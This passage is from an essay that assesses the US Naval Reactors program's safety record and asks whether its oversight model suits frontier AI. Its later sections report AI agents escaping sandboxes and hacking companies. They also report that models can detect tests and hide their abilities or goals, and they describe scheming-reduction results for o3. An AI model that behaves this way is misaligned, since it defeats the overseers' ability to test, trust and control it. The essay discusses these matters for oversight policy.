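The claim about radioactivity is also narrower than it may sound, since the Program does release some. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports that its ships and their support facilities released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity into harbors in 2025. (A curie is a unit for the rate of radioactive decay.) The amount released is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. The Program has released less than 0.002 curie within 12 miles of shore every year since 1971, and no more than 0.4 curie a year farther out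 since 1973.

Those totals leave out tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The Program releases up to 200 curies of it a year, nearly all of it far out at sea. There is good reason to count tritium separately, because its radiation is very weak and a single commercial power station releases more of it. But the 0.002 curie figure alone leaves out most of the radioactivity the Program releases.

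### Radiation exposure in 2025

Workers' radiation exposure is also very low. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports average doses in 2025 of 0.009 rem for shipyard workers and 0.006 rem for people in the fleet. The average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the federal limit for workers is 5 rem a year. The shipyards' total dose rose from 176 rem in 2024 to 236 rem in 2025 because more ships were in overhaul, and the fleet's total rose from 89 to 104 rem. The combined total for 2025 is about 2 percent of the 1966 peak. Since 1979, nobody in the Program has received more than 2 rem in a year.

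These doses may still do a little harm. By the standard method of estimating risk, a worker who receives 1 rem over a career, slightly more than the Program's average, has a 20.04 percent chance of dying of cancer instead of 20 percent. The true increase could be zero or about 50 percent larger than this estimate. Most studies of submarine crews and shipyard workers have found no link between their doses and cancer deaths, but one found that the risk of leukemia rose slightly with dose.

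The Program's count of injury claims is less reassuring, mainly because of how it is compiled. The main table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the Program's history, of which 73 succeeded. The Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. Since 2023 the Program has left new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs out of the table, on the grounds that the department was making awards without a scientific basis. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128, compared with the 73 successful claims in the table for all the years it covers.

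The Navy may be right about the science, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses in these cases were under 1 rem. It also discloses the omitted claims in a footnote. But the Program itself chose to leave them out of the table, so a reader who looked only at the table would not learn that successful claims had risen sharply.

### Thresher and Scorpion

Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, USS Thresher in April 1963 and USS Scorpion in May 1968, and 228 people died. The Program does not count either loss as a reactor accident, because it has found no evidence that fission products escaped from the fuel.

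Thresher lies 8,500 feet down off New England, and Scorpion more than 10,000 feet down southwest of the Azores. Survey teams sampled the water and seabed soon after each sinking and returned several times, most recently in 1998. They found traces of cobalt-60 in the sediment, a radioactive metal that reactor cooling water picks up from pipes and other parts. The traces amounted to less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. Some cooling water had therefore escaped, but the fuel seemed to be intact. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, the fuel's protective metal corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year, so it should hold for centuries. Scorpion also carried two nuclear torpedoes, and the samples showed no leak of plutonium from them.

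The reactor probably contributed to the loss of the submarine Thresher. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had most likely failed deep in the ship and that the spray had shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew then lost propulsion. They also could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise, apparently because ice had formed in the compressed-air system. Some later analysts think an electrical fault came first and there was no major flood until the hull collapsed. In both accounts, the reactor shut down automatically when the crew most needed its power to reach the surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

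The Navy has never established why Scorpion sank. The leading theories involve a torpedo or the ship's battery, not the reactor.

The loss of Thresher is consistent with the claim of no reactor accidents, but it shows a problem with using that claim to measure success. The reactor shutdown was safe for the core but dangerous for the crew. An office responsible for one part of a ship can meet its own standard even when the ship and everyone aboard are lost.

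### How small faults reach headquarters

Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety is improving, so Naval Reactors concentrates on much smaller events. It ranks problems as incidents, near misses or deficiencies, based on a pyramid that the industrial safety writer H. W. Heinrich made popular. The pyramid shows many minor faults beneath each serious accident, and the theory is that correcting those faults leads to fewer accidents.

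NASA described how the office teaches this to officers about to take command of a ship. One instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity, and a second talks about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The officers learn that a captain who worries about picocuries should never have to deal with megacuries.

After a mistake, such as a sailor opening the wrong valve during a drill, someone in charge quickly gathers the people involved for a meeting called a critique. It is meant to establish what happened, not to assign blame, and to agree on any immediate correction. After the most significant events, senior managers usually hold a separate meeting to work out the underlying causes, choose longer-term corrections and decide how to check that these worked. Keeping the meetings separate probably helps, because people can describe what they did before anyone discusses whose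 fault it was.

This reporting system is useful inside the Program but gives outsiders little to measure. In radiation work, a deficiency includes anything that someone could have done better. The office has also repeatedly widened its definition of an incident to include smaller faults as performance improved. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues warn in their radiation report against judging performance over time by counting incidents or deficiencies. As a steadier measure, they use the Department of Energy's requirement for a formal investigation board whenever someone receives an external dose of 10 rem or more. The Program has never had such a case. That is good evidence against serious overexposure, but 10 rem is twice the annual limit, so the measure leaves out nearly everything a cautious overseer would want to know.

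The Program publishes a count of near misses involving ordinary hazards, such as falls and electric shocks, at its laboratories and training sites. There were 51 in 2025, compared with 36 to 39 in each of the previous four years. The workplace safety report by Mueller and colleagues describes an overall downward trend over nearly 20 years, but the count rose in 2025. Better reporting can raise such a count, but the report also mentions real lapses, including construction subcontractors who used fall protection improperly.

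Even a good record on falls would be weak evidence that the reactors are safe. Injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery were improving before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Investigators found that the company had mistaken the drop in injuries for evidence that its equipment was safe.

### What the 1991 review found

GAO's review, now 35 years old, is still the most thorough outside check of the Program's reporting. GAO staff spent 14 months on the review, which GAO undertook partly because the Program had historically had little external oversight.

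GAO told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), GAO's summary of that testimony, reports that the laboratories and training sites complied fully with federal and state standards for radioactive releases, and that GAO found no indication in the records that anyone had exceeded the annual exposure limit. The full report that August concluded that the laboratories measured exposures accurately and that exposures were generally lower than at commercial nuclear plants and other Department of Energy sites.

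GAO read 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports from the training reactors, or about 14 percent. If it chose them at random and 20 of the 12,000 described something serious, it had about a 5 percent chance of missing all 20. Its review is therefore strong evidence that serious events were rare at these reactors, but weaker evidence that there were none. GAO also had other ways to find serious events, such as its invitation to employees.

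Earlier, in 1983, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, examined radiation controls at one of the shipyards, Portsmouth, as part of a study of deaths among its workers. It found the dose records complete and thought it extremely unlikely that the yard had unreported accidents or exposures. The two reviews agree, but neither covered reactors at sea.

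### False records and cheating

This reporting depends on people writing down what they actually did, and sometimes they have not. In 2007 sailors on the submarine USS Hampton skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry for about a month, then filled in the records as if they had done them. A routine Navy examination near the end of a deployment discovered this. The Navy disciplined several of the crew and removed the captain. It said the lapse had never endangered the crew or the public. That is plausible, because bad water chemistry usually damages a plant slowly, through corrosion. But slow damage also makes false entries worrying, because it might appear years after the people responsible had left the ship.

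Cheating on examinations has been a more persistent problem. In 2010 the Navy removed the captain of another submarine, USS Memphis, after a cheating scandal involving about a tenth of the crew. A larger case came to light in early 2014, when a sailor at the Charleston training site reported that colleagues had offered him the answers to a test. Experienced instructors took the test to qualify as supervisors in the reactor plant. Investigators found that the cheating had gone on since at least 2007, and the Navy removed at least 34 sailors. It said the training reactors had operated safely throughout.

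Charleston is the most troubling of these cases for Naval Reactors' oversight. The site had its own field representatives, and headquarters probably conducted about three of its regular evaluations, which review training, while the cheating continued. The instructors were supposed to teach new operators the office's standards of honesty. No reactor failed as a result, but the office was relying on qualifications that some people had not earned.

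Shipyards and suppliers have had similar problems. In 2009 an inspector at Newport News Shipbuilding admitted approving welds without examining them, and the yard had to review thousands of joints on submarines and an aircraft carrier. In 2017 an employee at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, discovered that a metallurgist there had been falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls since the 1980s. In September 2024 Newport News told the Navy that some of its welders had not followed required procedures. The Navy secretary told Congress that the problem affected 26 ships, three of which were already in service, including the submarine USS Hyman G. Rickover. The Navy judged all three safe to operate.

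None of these shipyard and supplier cases seems to have involved a known defect in a reactor plant. The foundry's steel was for hulls, and the Navy described the parts affected in 2024 as not critical. Navy offices outside Naval Reactors supervise this kind of work, so these are mostly failures of their inspections. But the same yards build the reactor compartments, sometimes with workers who have similar training and face the same deadlines.

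As far as public accounts show, fellow workers, examiners from outside the ship and the companies themselves uncovered these cases, and field representatives uncovered none of them. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the field offices. When a representative finds a false record, it is usually corrected within the Program without publicity, so outsiders know about some of the cases representatives missed but almost none of those they caught.

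Falsified records cast little doubt on the claim that no reactor accident has happened, but they cast more on the everyday evidence, such as completed checks and passed examinations, that headquarters uses to decide whether a ship is running well. A sailor can invent a chemistry reading, but a damaged core would be much harder to hide from the shipyard that had to replace it, the doctors treating the crew, and the thousands of people who later left the Navy. Japan also takes its own radiation measurements when American nuclear ships visit.

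### What 7,600 reactor-years can prove

Even if every accident would have become known, a record of none can only put an upper limit on the accident rate. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of completing *n* reactor-years without one is *e*^(−*rn*). This chance is 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, which for 7,600 reactor-years means a rate of 3/7,600, or about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. At any higher rate, the chance of having no accidents would be less than 5 percent, so statisticians call this rate a 95 percent upper bound.

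At a rate of one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. The true rate is probably well below this bound, but showing that requires other evidence, such as tests and engineering analysis.

The table compares this bound with others. The commercial figures are approximate and count only Three Mile Island as an accident.

| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents | 95% upper bound on the rate |
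|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors through 2024 | 7,600 | 0 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The same, if Thresher counts | 7,600 | 1 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Naval Reactors from mid-2003 through 2024 | 2,200 | 0 | 1 in 730 |
| US commercial reactors through 2024 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,050 |
| US commercial reactors since Three Mile Island | 4,500 | 0 | 1 in 1,500 |

Naval Reactors has the best record in the table, but its lead over the commercial industry is smaller than its reputation suggests. Commercial reactors account for about 40 percent of the two groups' combined reactor-years, so if both groups were equally safe, a single accident would have about a 40 percent chance of being commercial. Some people would also count Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit where some fuel melted in 1966. If it is included, the chance that both accidents would be commercial is about 16 percent. Neither figure is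 low enough to show that naval reactors are safer.

The commercial industry, which has a separate regulator, has also had no such accident since 1979. So a long clean record does not require Naval Reactors' combination of powers.

Naval and commercial reactor-years are also probably not comparable. A large commercial reactor produces many times more power than a submarine's, runs near full power most of the time and holds far more radioactive material. A naval reactor often runs at low power or sits shut down in port, which makes a serious accident less likely and would limit the release if one happened. But it also has to change power quickly and survive battle, and its crew lives beside it.

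The calculation also treats each reactor-year as independent, but many ships share a design. By 2003 the Program had put 27 plant designs into 210 ships, according to NASA. If one design had a hidden flaw that appeared only after 30 years, thousands of earlier reactor-years would not have exposed it. Similarly, the low figure for the period since 2003 means there is much less evidence about how safe the office is under its recent directors, as opposed to under Rickover.

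Near misses could fill some of this gap. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. There was no accident, but the plant had been much closer to one than its owner or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had thought. The Commission studies such events and estimates how likely each was to lead to core damage. Naval Reactors could presumably make the same estimates from its event reports, but outsiders have none to compare with the Commission's and don't know what the Navy's worst near misses were.

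### Why there has been no accident

The office's oversight may explain its safety record, but the design of its reactors may also explain it. According to the Department of Energy, the reactors are small and "inherently stable," and can adjust to changes in operation without immediate action by the crew. They also have wider margins and longer response times than the Shuttle had, and NASA counted duplicate equipment among their layers of protection. A design like this tolerates some mistakes, and might have produced a good record even with mediocre inspectors.

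Naval Reactors also helps operators by allowing only control-panel alarms that require someone to act. Its plants do not routinely run with any alarm left uncorrected. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident and about 100 more went off when it began, so operators had to work out which ones mattered.

But these features are partly a result of the oversight, because Naval Reactors sets the design requirements. SL-1, the Army reactor that killed three men in 1961, shows how much one requirement can matter. While the men were working on the shut-down reactor, one of them pulled the central control rod too far out, and that alone was enough to start a violent surge of power. Naval Reactors requires a core to stay shut down even with one rod stuck outside it, so a core that met this rule would not have reacted the same way. The Army and Navy programs both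 used small reactors, but they had different designs and different overseers.

Stable technology has also helped. The office has kept to pressurized-water reactors, and NASA found that it avoids changing a design or procedure unless the benefit is clear. Engineers can therefore learn from a fault in one ship and correct it in the next, which would be much harder if each generation of ships used a different kind of reactor. Again, the office deserves some of the credit for staying with one technology, though it could do so because the Navy was willing to accept gradual improvement.

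Money is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Naval Reactors can pay for extra testing, thick shielding and a year of training before an operator goes to sea, and it does not have to sell electricity at a competitive price. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because the Space Shuttle program also spent billions of dollars a year and still lost two crews.

The Soviet navy is a useful comparison because it also ran a large, secret fleet that relied mainly on pressurized-water reactors. It had several serious reactor accidents. In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost the coolant from one of its reactors in the North Atlantic. The ship had no adequate backup cooling system, so crew members went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1968 fuel failed in one of K-27's liquid-metal reactors, exposing the crew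 to radiation and killing several of them. In August 1985 workers refueling K-431 at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, lifted the reactor's lid incorrectly and pulled the control rods up with it. The reactor's power surged, causing an explosion that killed ten people and contaminated the shipyard.

These accidents show that military discipline is not enough to make a pressurized-water reactor safe in a submarine. The Soviet government kept the K-19 accident from the public for decades, so people outside the navy could not press for changes after it.

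Oversight does not explain the whole difference between the two navies' safety records, though. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with the United States and rushed early submarines to sea with poor workmanship. It built about 250 nuclear submarines in many different designs, most of them with two reactors, and had too few facilities to maintain so large a fleet. It relied partly on conscripts who served for only a few years. Its inspectors also had less power to delay a ship. Each of these differences would have made accidents more likely, so the comparison cannot show how many of the accidents better inspectors would have prevented.

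The British navy is a better test of the American form of oversight because its technology and training are closer to the American navy's. Its regulators are separate from its reactor program, and it too reports no reactor accident. Britain has far fewer reactor-years, so its record is weaker evidence, but it gives no sign that this separation makes reactors more dangerous.

The American record most likely resulted from several causes that reinforced one another. The office had the authority to demand a forgiving design and enough money to pay for it. It then kept the technology stable long enough to learn its faults, while inspectors and field representatives kept shipyards and crews from using up the safety margins. Accident statistics cannot show how much each cause contributed. A government that copied the field offices but had no authority over the design would have only part of this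 system, and nobody has measured how well that part works alone.

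## Whether the model suits frontier AI as a technology

The argument for overseeing frontier AI in the same way has four premises:

1. Some of the work at frontier AI developers could cause a catastrophe, and part of it has to be secret.
2. Secrecy prevents the public from checking that work, so experts on the inside have to check it.
3. Naval Reactors shows that such experts can keep a dangerous technology safe if they have enough authority.
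4. Frontier AI resembles naval reactors in whatever made this possible.

Forgiving designs, ample money and a stable technology probably contributed to the naval record too, so the third premise is only partly right, which makes the fourth more important. If AI lacks those advantages, a government could copy the oversight and still get worse results.

### Who has made the comparison

Most writers who bring up Rickover when discussing AI want the government to build something faster. For example, naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez wrote War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* while the Pentagon was still setting up a joint AI center. They wanted one officer, answerable to the Chief of Naval Operations, to get AI combat systems into the fleet. They complained that the Navy's existing AI projects were small, lacked urgency and kept losing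 money to older programs.

McLemore and Jimenez also cared about safety. They wanted operators to learn enough theory not to trust an algorithm blindly, and they thought accountable military personnel, rather than the companies that build AI weapons, should oversee them. But the office they proposed would have overseen the Navy's own weapons, not the general work of AI companies.

Hilger (2018) also used Rickover's program as a case study in developing military AI, and praised the decision to start with the hardest problem, designing a reactor plant for a submarine before one for land. ChinaTalk's *Rickover’s Lessons* applies Rickover's career to industrial policy, and Clare applies it to the question of how one person can drive defense innovation.

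People who use nuclear technology as a model for AI safety usually have civilian power stations in mind. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* cites nuclear power and aviation as fields where governments supervise companies that know more than the governments do. Naval Reactors, by contrast, tries to know as much as its contractors.

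Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on research a little closer to the Navy's work. Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued that people and AI systems doing dangerous work together must function as a "high-reliability organization," an idea researchers developed by studying how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid avoid accidents. Dietterich drew lessons for developing and using AI, but not for supervising the companies that make it.

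None of these writers makes the whole argument set out above. It combines claims that different people have made for different purposes.

### Reasons for and against secrecy

Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe now come from the industry as well as its critics. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, AI that improves itself, and loss of human control as potentially catastrophic risks. The US government also treats some models as dangerous. According to ARI (2026), an AI policy group, the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models by August 2026.

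Some of the more dramatic predictions are disputed. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that AI systems will overthrow governments by military force. But Steckler accepts that AI agents have escaped from sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), hacked companies and probed government websites, and says this warrants serious concern. The first half of the first premise therefore seems sound even if the worst scenarios are unlikely.

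The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that contain the model's abilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights. A spy who steals the drawings of a naval reactor still needs uranium, a shipyard and years of work to build it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run the model, and can do so without any of the developer's safeguards.

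Some test results also need to stay secret. If evaluators find that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they can safely publish that conclusion, but publishing the model's answers would give the same help to anyone who read them.

Much other AI work is hidden because no one has to disclose it. Developers use some models internally before release and others without ever releasing them. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this can be riskier than public use. Employees may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other models. Customers, independent researchers and reporters see none of this, so they cannot warn anyone about problems.

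Internal use is also important to the companies. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code, and that OpenAI's chief executive aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This closed, high-stakes work is the part of the AI industry most like a naval laboratory. Kwon and Casper contrast it with civilian nuclear sites, where government inspectors are present and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

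There are good arguments for openness too. Unlike the Navy with its reactors, AI companies let the public use many of their models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who say the world of nuclear weapons has "no comparable analog" to such a release. Release spreads the danger, but it also lets a great many people look for faults. Kwon and Casper note that companies often make real improvements once a problem becomes public.

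Secrecy may also fail. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Ord, whose study of the project is described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. A developer that put off safety research because it expected to keep a long secret lead might then have almost no time for it.

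Even successful secrecy can make an organization's decisions worse. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organization and the trust that cooperation requires. An opinion article in Common Dreams similarly argues that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent from atomic scientists who objected to the military use of their work. The dispute at Knolls over what employees could tell outsiders was a smaller example.

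The best policy is probably to keep much less secret than Naval Reactors does. Weights and detailed instructions for causing harm need protection. So do the exact questions in a safety test, partly because a developer could train a model to pass them. But most safety requirements do not need to be secret. Publishing a rule that a developer must be able to shut down every copy of a model, for example, would help an attacker very little, and it would let outside experts point out what the rule had missed.

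The second premise also goes too far. Whoever checks secret work needs access to it, but can work outside the office that directs it. Britain's naval regulators have such access and a separate chain of command. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous audits of AI companies that would cover their models, their internal use of models, their information security and how they make decisions about safety.

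### How an AI model differs from a reactor

Naval Reactors can set requirements that an engineer can check by calculation, such as its rule about a stuck control rod. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, civilian regulators also set a numerical limit, requiring that a reactor design be expected to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

AI has no agreed equivalent. ARI says the federal government was holding back models using "unspecified criteria." By then, three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants repeatedly observed that policymakers often do not understand current models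 well enough to write precise rules.

The companies' own rules were also vague when Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed them in September 2025. Developers had promised to add protections or stop work if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, but often had not defined those capabilities clearly. Only xAI had named the tests it would use, but it had not decided what scores would make it act. This is a problem for on-site oversight because a field representative can't write a deficiency report without a requirement to cite.

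AI also changes much faster than reactors do. Naval Reactors has kept to one type of reactor, so what an engineer learns at the Bettis school stays useful for decades. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 model scored 25 percent on a very hard mathematics test on which o1, released months earlier, had scored 2 percent, and both models are now long out of date.

Models inside a company may change even faster, because no customers are relying on a stable version. Kwon and Casper say that developers can keep retraining these models and connecting them to other systems, with no natural point at which to stop and inspect them. If a headquarters team visited every two years, as it does at the shipyards, most of what it had examined last time would be gone. Staff who worked at the site every day would be more likely to notice changes. So field offices might suit AI better than the Navy's large book of specifications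 does.

The third difference is how long people have to respond to a fault. A naval reactor is stable and usually gives its operators a lot of time. Some AI failures would also be slow, such as a criminal using a public model over several weeks to plan an attack. But an agent that can run code could break into another computer system before anyone had read its first command. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions the possibility of a model improving itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, and calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted.

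An AI model is in one way easier to stop than a reactor, because a reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down, while a model does nothing once its computers are off. Hastings-Woodhouse says pausing a training run is technically simple and that getting permission would take longer. But stop-work authority at the developer's site is enough only while the developer controls every copy of the model. It can't stop a copy run by someone who stole the weights, or one the model has made of itself elsewhere.

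Stopping a system can also be dangerous if people depend on it. McLemore and Jimenez pointed out that shutting down a military AI during a fight might not be the safest choice overall, and USS Thresher's crew lost propulsion when the reactor shut itself down. For fast failures, AI developers would need automatic limits that work before a person can react. SUBSAFE may be a better guide to those limits than Naval Reactors.

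The most serious difference is probably in testing. An X-ray of a weld gives the same result whether or not the weld is in a test. Naval Reactors can therefore expect a plant that passes its tests to behave the same way at sea.

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from real use, which would allow them to hide their abilities or goals. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, reported trying to train models not to break rules secretly. The rate of such behavior in one model, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test, and this suspicion made them behave better, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

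AI models, like sailors but unlike reactors, can behave better when they are being watched. Unannounced visits by Naval Reactors' field representatives help show how people behave when they aren't expecting an inspection. An AI overseer could similarly monitor models during their ordinary work inside the company instead of relying on formal tests.

The field representatives at Charleston did not uncover the cheating there. Detecting deception may be the hardest problem for AI overseers, and it is where the Navy's evidence is weakest. That evidence is strongest for overseeing machines that cannot deceive anyone.

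A good organization may be able to work safely with parts that are not fully reliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, says that high-reliability organizations have sometimes done this when they knew about the weaknesses and actively worked around them. It also repeats Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. An AI company could copy the Navy's critiques and audits within a year, but its staff might take much longer to believe that their managers wanted to hear bad news.

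### How the Navy wrote its first reactor requirements

The best reply to these objections is that they compare today's AI with a naval program that has had 78 years to mature. Naval Reactors had no settled requirements in 1948 either, and wrote them while building Nautilus.

*Nuclear Navy*, the Atomic Energy Commission's history of the program (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), says that no one in the world had the knowledge needed to design a propulsion reactor. Rickover's staff were surprised by how little anyone knew even about water, including how metals dissolve in it at high temperature. The U.S. Naval Institute (1970) lists other open questions: whether radiation would break the water down into hydrogen and oxygen faster than the plant could tolerate, whether the fuel would corrode or weaken, and whether the ship's motion would make the reactor unstable.

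The office answered these questions with experiments. For example, scientists at Argonne and Oak Ridge irradiated capsules of water and found that the water's breakdown was manageable. Rickover's staff then had the results from many laboratories compiled into about a dozen handbooks, beginning with one on liquid metals in June 1950. The handbooks gave later engineers a basis for written requirements.

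Zirconium is an example of how a requirement developed. Rickover chose zirconium for the core in 1947 because it absorbs few neutrons, but the country's only producer of the purest form made about 86 pounds of it in 1948, at $135 to $235 a pound. In 1949 he was pressing for faster production before his office had decided exactly how pure the metal had to be. In July 1950 he accepted purity and corrosion standards that Argonne and Bettis had proposed, and approved a plant at Bettis designed to make 3,000 pounds a month. The plant was running a little over twelve weeks later.

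Other decisions changed late in the work. Argonne had designed a complicated mechanism inside the reactor to move the control rods in groups. In June 1951 a small team from headquarters and Bettis spent ten days getting past their distrust of each other before agreeing that the mechanism would never be reliable and that nobody could maintain it once the reactor had run. Bettis had to give each rod its own drive. Late in 1952, with the land prototype almost finished, the engineers replaced the cadmium in the rods with hafnium.

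Until it had firm rules, the office relied on evidence and caution. Contractors had to show convincingly that their equipment would work, which, according to Hewlett and Duncan, took "almost endless testing." The designers also looked for an inherently stable reactor, because controlling reactors was still a new skill.

They then built a full propulsion plant inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert, with a tank of water around it to imitate the sea. The plant was almost identical to the one for Nautilus, so engineers could find a fault in Idaho and correct it on the ship.

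The Nautilus project moved quickly and took risks. In 1951 the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission decided to go ahead with the ship's plant before the prototype had run, because waiting would have delayed Nautilus by two years. A history from Idaho National Laboratory describes a later risk, when the crew ran the prototype long enough to simulate an Atlantic crossing. A condenser tube and then a steam generator began to leak, and the Westinghouse staff argued about whether to shut down. The leaks did not endanger anyone, and the run continued to its end at 96 hours. According to the history, an accident might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible.

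The Nautilus project shows that a strong overseer can start work before the rules are settled. An office for AI could begin with capable engineers, demand evidence and write requirements as it learned. Reactors were also new in 1948, so the newness of AI does not by itself rule out technical oversight.

The comparison holds less well for what the engineers were trying to learn. They had earlier work to build on, since according to the Naval Submarine League the first controlled chain reaction took place more than ten years before the one in the prototype. They also knew which physical failures they had to prevent, such as melted fuel and escaping radiation. They were less sure how much radiation was safe. Rickover consulted the geneticist Hermann Muller about this and accepted that the limits might have to change. But the engineers could measure a radiation dose, while no comparable unit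 exists for how likely a model is to deceive its developer.

Naval Reactors could build on its earlier experiments because their results remained valid. Zirconium that resisted corrosion in hot water in 1950 would still resist it in 1960. A safety test of one AI model, however, may not apply to the next, or even to the same model after the company gives it access to more systems. AI overseers might therefore have to repeat much of their work every few months.

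A developer can test a model before release, as Naval Reactors tested its prototype in Idaho, and can even improve on that method because the tested copy is identical to the released one. Imitating real use so well that the model can't detect the test is much harder. The prototype's desert site also kept the risk of a reactor accident away from cities. An AI test site with an internet connection offers less protection, since agents have already escaped from closed environments.

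The choice of a stable reactor may be the most useful part of the Nautilus story for AI. The engineers understood reactor control poorly, so they chose a design that needed less of it. An AI overseer could likewise refuse to approve a more capable model if a less capable one would be easier to control. To do this, it would need technical authority over the design, which an overseer that only inspected finished models would lack.

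### A single government project

The naval model would fit AI best if the government directed the work itself. Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should undertake it. The project would put the federal government in control of all US development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

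Centralization would remove some of the obstacles. The government could help protect the weights, and it could set the same limits for everyone without worrying that the least careful American company would gain an advantage.

Under the proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or stop the most important steps. The board would vote before and after a model's main training, before staff used the model for their own work, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe, and win more than a simple majority of the board's votes. A naval reactor similarly needs permission to go critical, but one director decides instead of a board.

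Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once by contacting a designated colleague, who would have to avoid interacting with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from more senior managers and eventually from the board. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate audit team and another group to estimate risks, so the project would divide some of the powers that Naval Reactors combines.

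But central control would not make the models any easier to test or understand. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. That would test an overseer more than a delayed submarine would, because nobody could say when the pause would end.

The reason for starting the project could make that pressure worse. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. An AI office whose purpose was to beat China would have a stronger conflict of interest than Naval Reactors has.

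Gibbons also objects to letting one person make decisions that could harm millions, whether that person is a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. The same objection applies to a director with Rickover's powers over the country's only AGI project, so the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal looks like a sensible departure from the naval model.

The idea also does not fit current conditions well. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting contrasted the Manhattan Project, which people in Washington often cite as a model, with frontier AI, which private companies mostly develop outside government.

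### Research on nuclear comparisons

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on the nuclear field to make recommendations about AI. It sorts them into four subjects: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last is close to the question of whether to copy Naval Reactors, and the agencies Hatz discusses under it are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration.

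The works on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate, and some call for deep technical expertise and oversight of an AI model throughout its development, testing and use. Naval Reactors has the expertise and is responsible for its reactors throughout their lives, but it is not an outside body. Some researchers would let private auditors review a company's management and security while government experts handled the tests most critical to safety.

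Across all four subjects, researchers agree that several differences make nuclear policies hard to transfer to AI. AI is software, which is difficult to monitor. It develops very quickly, and private companies lead the work. Countries also do not agree about its dangers the way they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. The comparison gives people terms for describing a problem, shows them failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. People can also benefit from learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

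This is reasonable, but Hatz's selection of works probably favors it. A study had to use nuclear history to make a recommendation about AI, so one that found nothing useful in that history was unlikely to be included. Hatz also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing lessons from a single case, and Naval Reactors is a single case.

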